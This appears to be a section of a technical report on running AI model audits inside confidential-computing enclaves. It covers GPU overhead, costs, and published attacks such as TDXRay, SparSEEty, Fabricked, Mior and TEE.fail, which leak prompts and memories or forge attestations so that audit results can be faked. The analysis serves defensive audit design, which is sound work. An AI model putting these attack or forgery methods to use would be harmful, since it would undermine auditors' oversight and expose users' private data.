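Asad and Grunseid tested the effect with a stripped-down imitation of a language model that needed about 181 commands per step. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, confidential computing raised the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When the GPU replayed a recording of the whole sequence, the time rose from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or about 4%. An added 12 microseconds per command explains 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in the slow case, and Asad and Grunseid treat that figure of 12 microseconds as a minimum.

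Real servers fall between these extremes. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, normally breaks its recording at each attention layer, so the processor still sends about 185 commands per step. This made the test take 50% longer with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Encryption and decryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time, so a faster cipher would hardly have helped.

Confidential mode also causes a delay when the GPU sends each new token back to the processor. The processor normally prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU then sits idle. This reduced the throughput of SGLang, another program for serving models, by 34% to 39% with Qwen3-8B on one B200. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate thread, and the time per token returned to normal.

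Yin and Wang traced nearly all of a 26% throughput loss on a B300 to small copies that each took 44 times as long as usual, and their tests ruled out sending commands as the cause. The two teams used different models and software, so each may be right about its own system. Both found that the fix is to communicate less often, or at least to keep the waiting off the critical path.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

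*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early figures. On an H100 handling one request at a time with confidential computing on, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 6.9% of its throughput, and a compressed 70-billion-parameter version had no measurable loss. However, the larger model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second even in ordinary mode, which is too slow for a delay of a few milliseconds per token to be noticeable. Its result is therefore weak evidence of the slowdown on a well-tuned server.

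For the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues quote NVIDIA's figure of "less than 5%" instead of a measurement of their own. They call it "compute overhead", so it may well be right for the GPU's arithmetic, but a whole server can slow down much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured overheads of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of Google Cloud machine as the trial used. They did not investigate the causes, and Gemini runs on Google's own server software, so the trial's overhead could have been higher or lower.

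Newer GPUs can make the overhead worse. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential mode made each command take about twice as long on an H200 and about 3.5 times as long on the newer B300. A faster GPU also finishes its arithmetic sooner, so a fixed delay takes up more of each step. The time per token rose by 30% to more than 100% with standard vLLM, but the increase could be as low as 1% with software NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode.

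NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s. These tests also used adapted software. The main results compare as follows when converted to extra time:

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, five requests per second | 21% |
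| Yin and Wang | One H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 64% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, adapted SGLang | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, adapted SGLang | About 3% |
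| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, one request at a time, standard vLLM | 118% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once, adapted SGLang | 1% to 8% |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell GPUs or enclave services. These companies benefit from reporting low overhead, but several also published very poor results for standard software, which makes their good results easier to believe. Small differences are less reliable because many of the figures come from a single run. Asad and Grunseid once measured 16% overhead for a workload whose true overhead was 2%, because an earlier job had left the GPU in a bad state.

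The overhead depends partly on how the auditor runs the 400 conversations. On eight B300s, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of 118% for a single request, but 49% for 32 longer requests run at once. The enclave should therefore run many conversations at the same time, each with its own temporary copy of the memory.

The slowdown is larger for short answers. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, throughput fell by 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens but by only 1.1% with answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. The auditor's answers are about 300 tokens each, so the slowdown would be near the higher figure.

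A user's memory also lengthens the prompt, and how this affects the throughput loss depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. As prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, whose attention layers were each split between GPUs. The loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, whose attention layers were not split.

### The price of reading activations

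Overhead depends heavily on the kind of test. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain's run of GLM-5.1 on eight H200s had an overhead of 6.7% in normal serving and 33.4% with activation hooks, which force the processor to send each operation separately instead of replaying a recorded sequence.

A control run supports this explanation. With the recordings off and no hooks attached, the overhead was 33.1%, compared with 38.3% with the hooks, so the hooks added only a few percentage points. These timings appear to come from a different model. Tinfoil sells confidential computing services, but its figures are consistent with independent measurements of the overhead per command.

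In the same timings, the hooks used to read activations slowed the run much more than the enclave did. Attaching them on an ordinary machine raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, about 3.5 times as long. The enclave then raised it to 2.168 seconds. An auditor who allows only for the enclave's extra third would badly underestimate how long it takes to read activations.

Better tools might avoid most of this slowdown. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) read activations with vLLM's usual optimisations turned on and kept at least 96% of its normal throughput. They used 4-billion-parameter models outside an enclave, so nobody yet knows whether the method works as well for a model like GLM-5.1 in confidential mode.

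### An enclave without a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues report that their Attestable Audits prototype costs 2.2 times as much as running on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as running on a GPU. Most of the first figure comes from renting a machine twice as expensive, which the enclave needed because some of the processor cores had to stay outside it. With the same number of cores, the enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 without it, an overhead of 11%.

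The second figure, 21.7, does not match the paper's price table, which lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. It is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, though the GPU ran an uncompressed version of the model.

At 300 tokens per answer, the 400 conversations would produce 120,000 tokens. Generating them would take about 18 hours and cost about $7 in the processor enclave, compared with about ten minutes and 14 cents on the GPU. The processor enclave is therefore affordable for one user and a small model, but a study of 1,000 users would take a single enclave about two years.

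### A budget for 100 GPU-hours

If the assistant runs on one B300 and produces about 1,200 tokens per second, roughly the rate Yin and Wang recorded for GPT-OSS-120B, one user's 120,000 tokens would take 100 seconds. At that rate, 3,600 users would take 100 GPU-hours. A 7% overhead would add 7 GPU-hours, and a 33% overhead would add 33.

Loading the model can add far more time than either. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader, nearly three times as long as one user's whole test. The loader sends everything through a single encrypted channel. They cut the time to 8.4 seconds by preparing several channels in advance and using them in parallel.

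If the parties require a fresh enclave for each user, so that nothing from one person's memory can remain when the next person's arrives, the model has to be loaded 3,600 times.

| Arrangement | GPU-hours at 7% overhead | GPU-hours at 33% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model once for everyone | 107 | 133 |
| Restart after every 50 users, standard loader | 113 | 139 |
| Restart for each user, fastest loader | 115 | 141 |
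| Restart for each user, standard loader | 394 | 420 |

The 33% column applies only if the original 100 hours already include the slowdown from the mode that the hooks require. Otherwise, reading activations could take about 350 GPU-hours on ordinary machines and 490 in an enclave, not counting any restarts.

The fastest loader's time is also optimistic because its channels were already set up and its data already cached, unlike on a machine that has just restarted. Another loader took 36 seconds without that preparation, so restarting for each of 3,600 users would add 36 GPU-hours instead of 8. Restarting after every 50 users would add little GPU time with any loader, but someone who broke into the enclave could reach up to 50 people's memories.

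The table leaves out the time to start the virtual machine, check its attestation and hash the weights. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation. One extra minute per user would add 60 GPU-hours, more than the enclave overhead at 33%. Attestation adds less once the machine is running. *OpenPcc* (2026), a framework for private AI services, reports that its security layer adds a single-digit percentage to the GPU time of each request.

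Two older experiments show why the model should stay on the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 45% to 70% higher throughput without the enclave when one H100 kept switching between three small models. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports losses of up to 88.2% when a model was too big for the GPU's memory and the system had to keep moving parts of it in and out.

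At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the arrangements in the table would cost between $535 and $2,100. Reviewing the code would cost $8,000 if two people each spent a 40-hour week reading it at $100 an hour, though the week is only a guess. On these assumptions, Trask and colleagues are right that people's time is now the main obstacle, at least for a test of this size. The extra computing would cost as much as the reviewers only if the ordinary test took about 23,000 GPU-hours at 7% overhead, or 4,800 at 33%.

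### Models across many GPUs

Dividing a model among more GPUs adds communication between them. Asad and Grunseid found that with encryption on, the speed of large transfers between B200s fell by 11% to 18%, and a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption may not be the main cause of the small-message delay, because Verma and Drean measured a similar delay per exchange on H200s, whose links between GPUs are unencrypted. They attribute it to the work that the GPU's firmware does to set up each exchange.

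Using fewer GPUs can save money. MiniMax-M2.7 had 1.5% overhead on four B200s, compared with about 3% on eight, and kept 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. The largest models can't run on fewer GPUs because they need the memory of many.

No published benchmark covers an enclave that spans several servers. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes an ordinary service that runs GLM-5.2 on 24 B300 GPUs in three servers, where some groups of GPUs process prompts and another generates the answers. The groups must exchange intermediate results for every prompt. In confidential mode, these results would have to cross the slow link to the processor at both the sending and receiving ends. A developer might have to rearrange its service for the audit, and the auditor would then want evidence that the rearranged version gives the same answers.

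NVIDIA's Rubin racks may avoid some of this by placing 72 GPUs in one enclave. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements. VentureBeat lists each Rubin GPU at 2.5 times the computing speed of its predecessor. If the fixed delays stayed the same, they would take up a larger share of each step's time, as they did in the move from the H200 to the B300.

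### Agents and personal fine-tuning

Tests of AI agents may cost much more than the 400 conversations. Forough and colleagues warn that results for single calls to a model apply only partly to agents that use tools and memory. An agent working alone makes one call after another, the pattern with the highest overhead. While the agent waits for a tool, the server may move its saved context out of the GPU to make room for other work. Yin and Wang found that when a server had to restore such contexts, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. A change to vLLM's scheduling reduced it to 413, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for a complete agent task.

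If a developer had to train personal adapters in an enclave to show where they came from, that training would add to the cost. In Verma and Drean's tests, throughput for training LoRA adapters fell by 32% with Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and by 30% with Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, so each adapter would take 42% to 48% longer to train. Throughput fell by only 18% to 21% when retraining every model layer, because the GPUs did more arithmetic for each exchange with the processor. For thousands of users, training the adapters in an enclave from the start would be cheaper than training them all again for an audit.

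## Attacks by software running on the host

In recent laboratory experiments, several research teams acted as the host and tried to steal a confidential virtual machine's secrets using only software. Some inferred secrets from which parts of memory the machine used, and others disabled the machine's protection. These experiments show what a determined host could do, but they do not measure how often hosts attempt such attacks.

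### Why encryption leaves access patterns visible

Encrypting memory hides what is stored there, but not which addresses a program uses. A program that looks up a secret word in a public table can therefore reveal the word. If it fetches row 7 for "diabetes" and row 12 for "asthma", anyone who sees it fetch row 7 knows the word is "diabetes" without decrypting anything.

The host can see such patterns because it still manages the server's memory. Intel TDX lets the host temporarily block access to a page, a 4,096-byte unit of memory, for legitimate reasons such as moving a virtual machine to another server. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, it stops and the host learns which page it needed. The virtual machine also shares the processor's caches with the host's software. A cache keeps recently used data in 64-byte lines, and the host can tell from small differences in timing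 whether the virtual machine has just used a particular line. The host can therefore narrow the location of the data from a whole page to one of the 64 lines within it.

Neither observation reveals much about a calculation that uses the same addresses in the same order for every input. Most of a language model's arithmetic is like this, so attackers have looked for exceptions. Two are the tokenizer and software that skips parts of the model to save time.

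### Recovering prompts from the tokenizer

Many current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. It splits each word into characters and looks them up in a vocabulary table. It then looks up neighbouring pairs in a second table, joins the pair with the highest priority, and repeats this until it can join no more pairs. Both tables are public, and their entries stay at the same addresses until the tokenizer restarts.

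Lee and colleagues use the word "BPE" as an example, with an underscore marking the space before it. The tokenizer first looks up the pairs "_B", "BP" and "PE". If it treats "_B" as a single unit in its next lookups, it must have merged the underscore and the B. An observer who continues in this way can work out every token without reading any encrypted memory.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed in *TDXRay* that the attack works on Intel TDX. They combined page blocking with cache timing to record the memory accesses of an unmodified virtual machine. From one recording per prompt, they recovered text that was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The attacker needs full control of the hypervisor, but not physical access or help from inside the virtual machine. The attacker must also find the tables in memory, which Lee and colleagues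 say can be done by sending prompts.

GPU confidential computing does not prevent this attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU. In the runs with memory, one recording could expose both the auditor's question and the retrieved memories. Text that is 90% correct might have errors in a password, but it would usually still reveal an illness or the kind of failure a question was meant to provoke. A developer could probably train on a slightly garbled question almost as well as on the original.

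The experiment was simpler than a commercial service. Each virtual machine had one virtual processor and 8 GB of memory, while a busy server handles many conversations at once, which might make the recordings harder to interpret. However, a developer attacking its own audit would have an advantage over an outsider because it writes the system prompt that comes before every question. It would therefore know part of the text in each recording and might use that part to locate the tables.

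Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks by following Intel's programming advice, and announces no patch. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says that the techniques are already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. AMD said the same about *SNPeek*, a study of side channels on AMD processors, although it has added features to its Zen 5 generation that address some of those channels.

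Programmers know which lookups involve secrets, so they could reasonably be made responsible for preventing leaks, but Hornetz and colleagues point out that they lack practical tools for measuring what their software leaks. In an audit, the programmers may also work for the developer, which could benefit from a leak. The auditor should therefore check that the tokenizer is protected before sending any questions.

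### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious RAM stores data so that the addresses a program uses reveal only how many lookups it makes, not what it is looking up. A standard version arranges the data as a tree, reads a whole path from the root to a leaf for every lookup, and assigns the item to a new random path. Lee and colleagues found that this made the tokenizer about 19 times slower. Users would wait 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of an answer, and up to 5.1 times as long with one model.

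Their own system, OTRO, adapts an older version called square-root ORAM. It shuffles a table of *N* entries into a secret order. Each lookup reads one position in the shuffled table and puts the entry in a small private store, which the program always searches from end to end. If the program needs an entry again, it takes the entry from the store and reads a dummy position in the table, so the host never sees a repeated position. After about √*N* lookups, or about 630 for a table of 400,000 entries, the program has to reshuffle the whole table. The lookups alone make the tokenizer 3.6 times slower, and reshuffling raises this to 114 times.

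Because a tokenizer never changes its tables, OTRO can keep several copies of them, each in a different secret order. It reshuffles used copies in the background while another copy handles the lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU can work on one chunk while the processor tokenizes the next.

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO on Intel TDX with an H100 GPU. For prompts of realistic length, the time to first token matched an unprotected tokenizer's with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They do not report a match for the fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, perhaps because a small model gives the GPU less work to do during the reshuffling, so more of the delay shows. OTRO also protects the step that turns the model's output back into text, without measurably slowing it.

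For an audit, this speed is convenient but not essential, because nobody is waiting for the 400 answers. Hornetz and colleagues built a slower oblivious tokenizer and consider the slowdown acceptable, since running the model still takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues cite slowdowns of 53 to 369 times for that tokenizer and call it impractical for a live service. Both judgements could be right, since an auditor could accept a longer delay than a live service's customers would.

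OTRO still lets the host see how long each prompt is, so the host could tell which runs had memory and estimate how much the software had retrieved for each question. Padding every prompt to the same length would hide both.

OTRO also doesn't protect the search that retrieves the memories. That search normally runs on the processor too, and it may read different entries for different questions. Neither team attacked a memory search, but a host might be able to tell from these reads which memories the search retrieved for each question. If the memory is short, the program could prevent this by reading every entry each time.

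### Recovering prompts and answers from skipped neurons

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a later stage, when the server runs the model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons, and in some models most of them output zero for any given token. A server can save time by not reading the weights that would only be multiplied by zero, but then which weights it reads depends on the text.

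These weights are large enough for the host to tell neurons apart. In most of the models the team tested, the weights it monitored for each neuron are 4,096 two-byte numbers, which fill two memory pages. A host that watches 100 neurons in the first layer gets 100 yes-or-no values for each token. In principle, 15 such values can distinguish 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the smallest vocabulary in the study. The attacker can then use its own copy of the model to find a likely token that would have produced the observed values.

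Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a program for serving language models, in an Intel TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors and no GPU. They tested the attack on five models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and five collections of text, including medical and legal material. By monitoring 100 neurons, they recovered prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

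Watching the neurons slowed the server by 3.7% to 7.2%. An auditor would struggle to notice a slowdown this small, because ordinary measurements of enclave overhead vary by more. When the team watched fewer neurons, some of the mistakes were in details such as dates. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", but the rest of the text was correct.

An oblivious tokenizer would not prevent this attack. The team assumed that the server already hid its vocabulary lookups, and still recovered the text from the neurons. The attack does require that the attacker know the model's base weights and that the server skip inactive neurons on the main processor. Two of the five models had few zero outputs, so the team changed the server to ignore the weakest half of the outputs in each layer.

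Jo and colleagues acknowledge that running the whole model on a GPU might defeat the attack. Some servers save GPU memory by leaving rarely active neurons on the CPU, so the team also tested what an attacker could learn from the less active half alone. For three models, the attack still produced perfect reconstructions from 50 neurons. With 400 neurons, it reached a BLEU score of 0.90 on the fourth model but only 0.03 on the fifth. It is therefore hard to predict how well the attack would work on a large commercial model split in this way.

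An audit can avoid the uncertainty by keeping all the weights in GPU memory. If some of the model has to run on the processor, the server can stop skipping neurons there, though this could make it up to twice as slow. The parties could include either setting in the measured software so the developer couldn't change it unnoticed.

### A host that already knows the weights

The SparSEEty attack requires the attacker to know the base weights, so it is harder for an independent cloud company that hosts a secret model. The company would first have to steal the weights or find a substitute. A developer that hosts its own model already has the weights and knows the tokenizer and inference code.

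The secrets most at risk from such a host are therefore the user's memory and the auditor's questions. If the developer can already read that memory in everyday use, the user may not lose much. But with a design like Google's planned memory, which only the user's devices can unlock, the test might give the developer its first chance to read what the assistant has stored.

Personal fine-tuning adds little protection. Jo and colleagues fine-tuned each of five models with a small private adapter, then tried to recover the text using only the public base model. The recovered text had a BLEU score of at least 0.98 for four models with 200 monitored neurons, and 0.91 for the fifth with 400. The adapters changed the first layer's activity too little to prevent recovery.

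An independent host, such as Microsoft in the 2024 trial, would have less reason to want the questions and would know less about the model. But the developer would have to consider whether the host could steal its weights, and even a slow leak could be serious.

*Telescope*, a study from Graz University of Technology, describes an attack that reads memory from a TDX virtual machine at 52.6 bits per second. The attacker observes the victim from the other hardware thread of the same processor core, and needs suitable sequences of instructions in the victim's software. At that speed, copying a typical memory of 21,000 bits would take under seven minutes, and a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 4,800 years. But the host may already have the encrypted weights on its disk, in which case the attacker would need only the 256-bit key, which would take about five seconds to copy once found.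 The enclave should therefore erase each key as soon as it finishes decrypting.

### Disabling AMD's protection

AMD's SEV-SNP depends on a reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A separate security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts. This processor also signs attestations and stores each virtual machine's policy, including whether the host may use debugging commands to read the machine's memory. An attacker who can mislead the security processor may be able to obtain data without having to infer it from access patterns.

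In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde did this with malicious start-up firmware. AMD's processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, and firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer sets up some of the routes between them. The team changed these routes so that the security processor's writes went to the wrong place, leaving the table incomplete. The hypervisor could then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware but does not need physical access to the server. AMD's security model treats both as untrusted, so the attack broke a protection that AMD had promised. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100% in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

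The same group at ETH Zurich has since found several related attacks, which it publishes under the name XCA. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes one that requires only control of the hypervisor. The attack stops the security processor from reading recent changes that the main processor still holds in its cache. Because the two processors then use different versions of the same data, the hypervisor can forge a virtual machine's records and turn on debugging. The attack worked every time on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor. The virtual machine could pass attestation while still being exposed to the host. In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) reached the security processor's data in a different way.

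Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior also leaves the ownership table incomplete, by diverting the security processor's writes to a graphics card the attacker controls. All 1,000 attempts to read and write a virtual machine's memory succeeded. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers normally have.

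In a second test, the Mior team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software. In the running example, a host could use such a report to persuade the auditor and the user to release the questions and the memory to a program that could copy both and return invented scores.

Skyfall gives the host less control. When a virtual machine fails to start, some of its saved data stays in the processor's cache, and the host can recover it by measuring small differences in timing. *SKYFALL* explains that the attack exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in 2025. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they made this easier by changing the test machine to pause when the key was exposed. The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could instead use a known technique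 to run the program one step at a time.

### Fixes, and what a verifier can check

AMD treats these attacks as flaws to repair, but leaves access-pattern leaks for programmers to handle. The Hacker News confirms a fix for Fabricked. AMD has issued security advisories for BreakFAST and Staleus, but XCA's account of Staleus does not mention a completed fix. For the newest attacks, AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and processor microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers the wider firmware packages for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

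The host has to install these updates, and a malicious host might not do so. AMD's attestation certificates record firmware versions, so the developer, the auditor and the user can refuse to send secrets to a machine running old firmware. They should set the minimum version from the latest advisories shortly before the test, because a minimum set months earlier might allow firmware that has since proved unsafe.

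Checking versions cannot protect against a flaw that is not yet public, so a valid attestation can only rule out known problems. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and disclosed it publicly the following April. Keeping such flaws secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix is sensible, but during those eight months an auditor could have checked everything correctly and still used a vulnerable machine.

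Choosing Intel for the test would avoid the published attacks on AMD's security processor. XCA says that Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no such processor at the root of its security. But the lack of a similar attack on Intel is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' designs but gave up on Intel's because its checks were proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough documentation and source code for them to continue, and this openness may partly explain why researchers have found more of its flaws.

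All of these attacks target the main processor, and none reads data directly from an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The attacks that take over a virtual machine should still threaten GPU inference, because the weights and prompts pass through that machine first. The last column of the table is therefore based partly on the system's design rather than on a demonstration with a confidential GPU.

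| Attack | Platform | Secret at risk in the running example | Patched? | Applies to GPU inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Questions and retrieved memories | No, but an oblivious tokenizer prevents the leak | Yes, because the tokenizer runs on the processor |
| SparSEEty | Intel TDX | Questions, retrieved memories and answers | No patch announced, but the server can stop skipping neurons | Only if part of the model runs on the processor |
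| Telescope | Intel TDX | The memory, and the keys to the weights | Unclear | Probably, through the virtual machine |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | All three secrets, and the truth of the result | Yes | Yes, through the virtual machine |
| BreakFAST | AMD SEV-SNP | All three secrets | Advisory issued | Yes, through the virtual machine |
| Staleus | AMD SEV-SNP | All three secrets, and the truth of the result | Advisory issued, with no completed fix reported by XCA | Yes, through the virtual machine |
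| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | All three secrets, and the truth of the result | Partly, with firmware for server makers planned for December 2026 | Yes, through the virtual machine |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Mainly keys, which could unlock the weights or the memory | Microcode listed, with firmware for server makers planned for November 2026 | Probably, through the virtual machine |

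## Attacks by someone with access to the machine, and forged attestations

A host can open a server's case as well as control its software. In September and October 2025, researchers published three cheap physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail matters most for an audit, because it works on current servers and the researchers used it to steal keys that Intel's attestations rely on.

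### Why encrypted memory still shows repeats

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same content at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Because the processor mixes the address into the encryption, the same data at two addresses produces different ciphertexts. But the processor doesn't mix in anything that changes between writes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this determinism a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

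Suppose the auditor's scoring program writes each verdict to the same place in memory, as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Someone watching the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory, would see one ciphertext whenever a run passed and another whenever it failed. Without any key, they could tell which of the 400 runs had the same verdict, and knowing one verdict would reveal the rest. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so this works only if the other bytes in the block also stay the same.

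Secret keys can leak in a similar way. To sign a message, a program may split its secret number into short pieces and use each piece to choose an entry from a table. An observer who can tell which entry the program fetches each time learns the pieces in order.

Intel's early enclaves, built for PCs, varied the encryption with every write, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to encrypt a terabyte, and varying the encryption at that scale would slow them down considerably. The server version also dropped the older design's protection against replayed data.

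### From older memory to current servers

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from Intel SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects a single program. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device costing less than 50 euros. The device makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, giving the attacker access to areas that the processor should protect, and it worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

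*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) extended these attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes, though another account gives fifteen. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. A host already has both, but an intruder who got into the building would still have to gain control of the operating system.

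The team extracted a key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign attestation reports for any software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not cover the memory bus. The team took signing keys from an encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not need AMD's attestation key, which Sakurai's account suggests would be harder to reach than Intel's, because Intel's enclaves hold such keys in main memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a separate weakness in AMD's attestation, which allowed software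 alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD processor derives its attestation keys.

The team presented an attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking into a GPU. This worked because a GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine using that GPU. With a forged Intel report as well, they could run a chat interface for a language model without an enclave and still pass NVIDIA's checks. They tested copies of real services, not the live ones.

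### What one stolen key would do to the test

A valid attestation report combines the measurement *M* of the software, a random number *n* from the party checking the report, and a hash of the enclave's public key. A host with a stolen Intel key can copy *M* from the agreed list, add each party's *n* and a hash of its own public key, and sign the result on any computer. The signature, the certificates, the random number and the measurement would all be correct.

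The auditor would then send the 200 questions to a machine that protects nothing, and the user's device would send the same machine the key to the memory. If the host were an independent cloud company, the developer would lose its weights in the same way. The host would need to attack only one machine to get the attestation key, and it could buy that machine and take as long as it liked.

Apple's rule that attestation should depend on two manufacturers would make a single stolen key less useful. But the evidence from the two manufacturers would have to provably come from the same machine, because the attack that got past NVIDIA's checks used a genuine report from another machine.

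### Stolen secrets and faked results

A host that wants only the secrets can run the agreed software in a genuine enclave, watch the memory bus, and return the true result without forging anything. If memory caused 18 failures and prevented 4, the auditor would receive those numbers and have no sign that anyone had read the questions. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of theft on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private with SGX. They took a private key directly from the enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking attestation.

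A forged attestation also lets the host fabricate the test result. A developer could run a more cautious model, or no model, and report that memory made no difference. Safeguards against impersonation may not stop an attacker from extracting secrets. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's safeguards would prevent an attacker from impersonating its servers with TEE.fail, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD enclave.

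*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that repeating a test on other hosts helps protect against faked results but makes theft more likely. Suppose the parties use three independent hosts, each with a 5% chance of cheating. The probability that at least one cheats and the secrets leak is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. A false result escapes notice only if all three cheat, which has a probability of 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000. The real figures are unknown, and a small falsification might pass as ordinary randomness in the model's answers, but adding hosts would still raise the risk of a leak and lower the risk of an undetected false result.

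The parties could repeat only the 200 runs without memory at a second site. This would add no risk for the user and would catch a developer that had substituted a different model for the whole test, but it would not detect tampering limited to the runs that used the memory.

### What the chip makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its enclaves are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel told Goodin that full protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own and run. AMD said that SEV-SNP can hinder offline reading of memory but does not cover tapping the bus of a running machine.

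NVIDIA replied that physical security and "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX" reduce the risk to GPUs. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers passed NVIDIA's checks using a forged TDX report.

Researchers who build on these chips often adopt the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), an attestation design for large generative models, treats tapping the memory bus and physically swapping GPUs as out of scope. That is a legitimate scope for research, but an auditor using the design would have to address those attacks separately.

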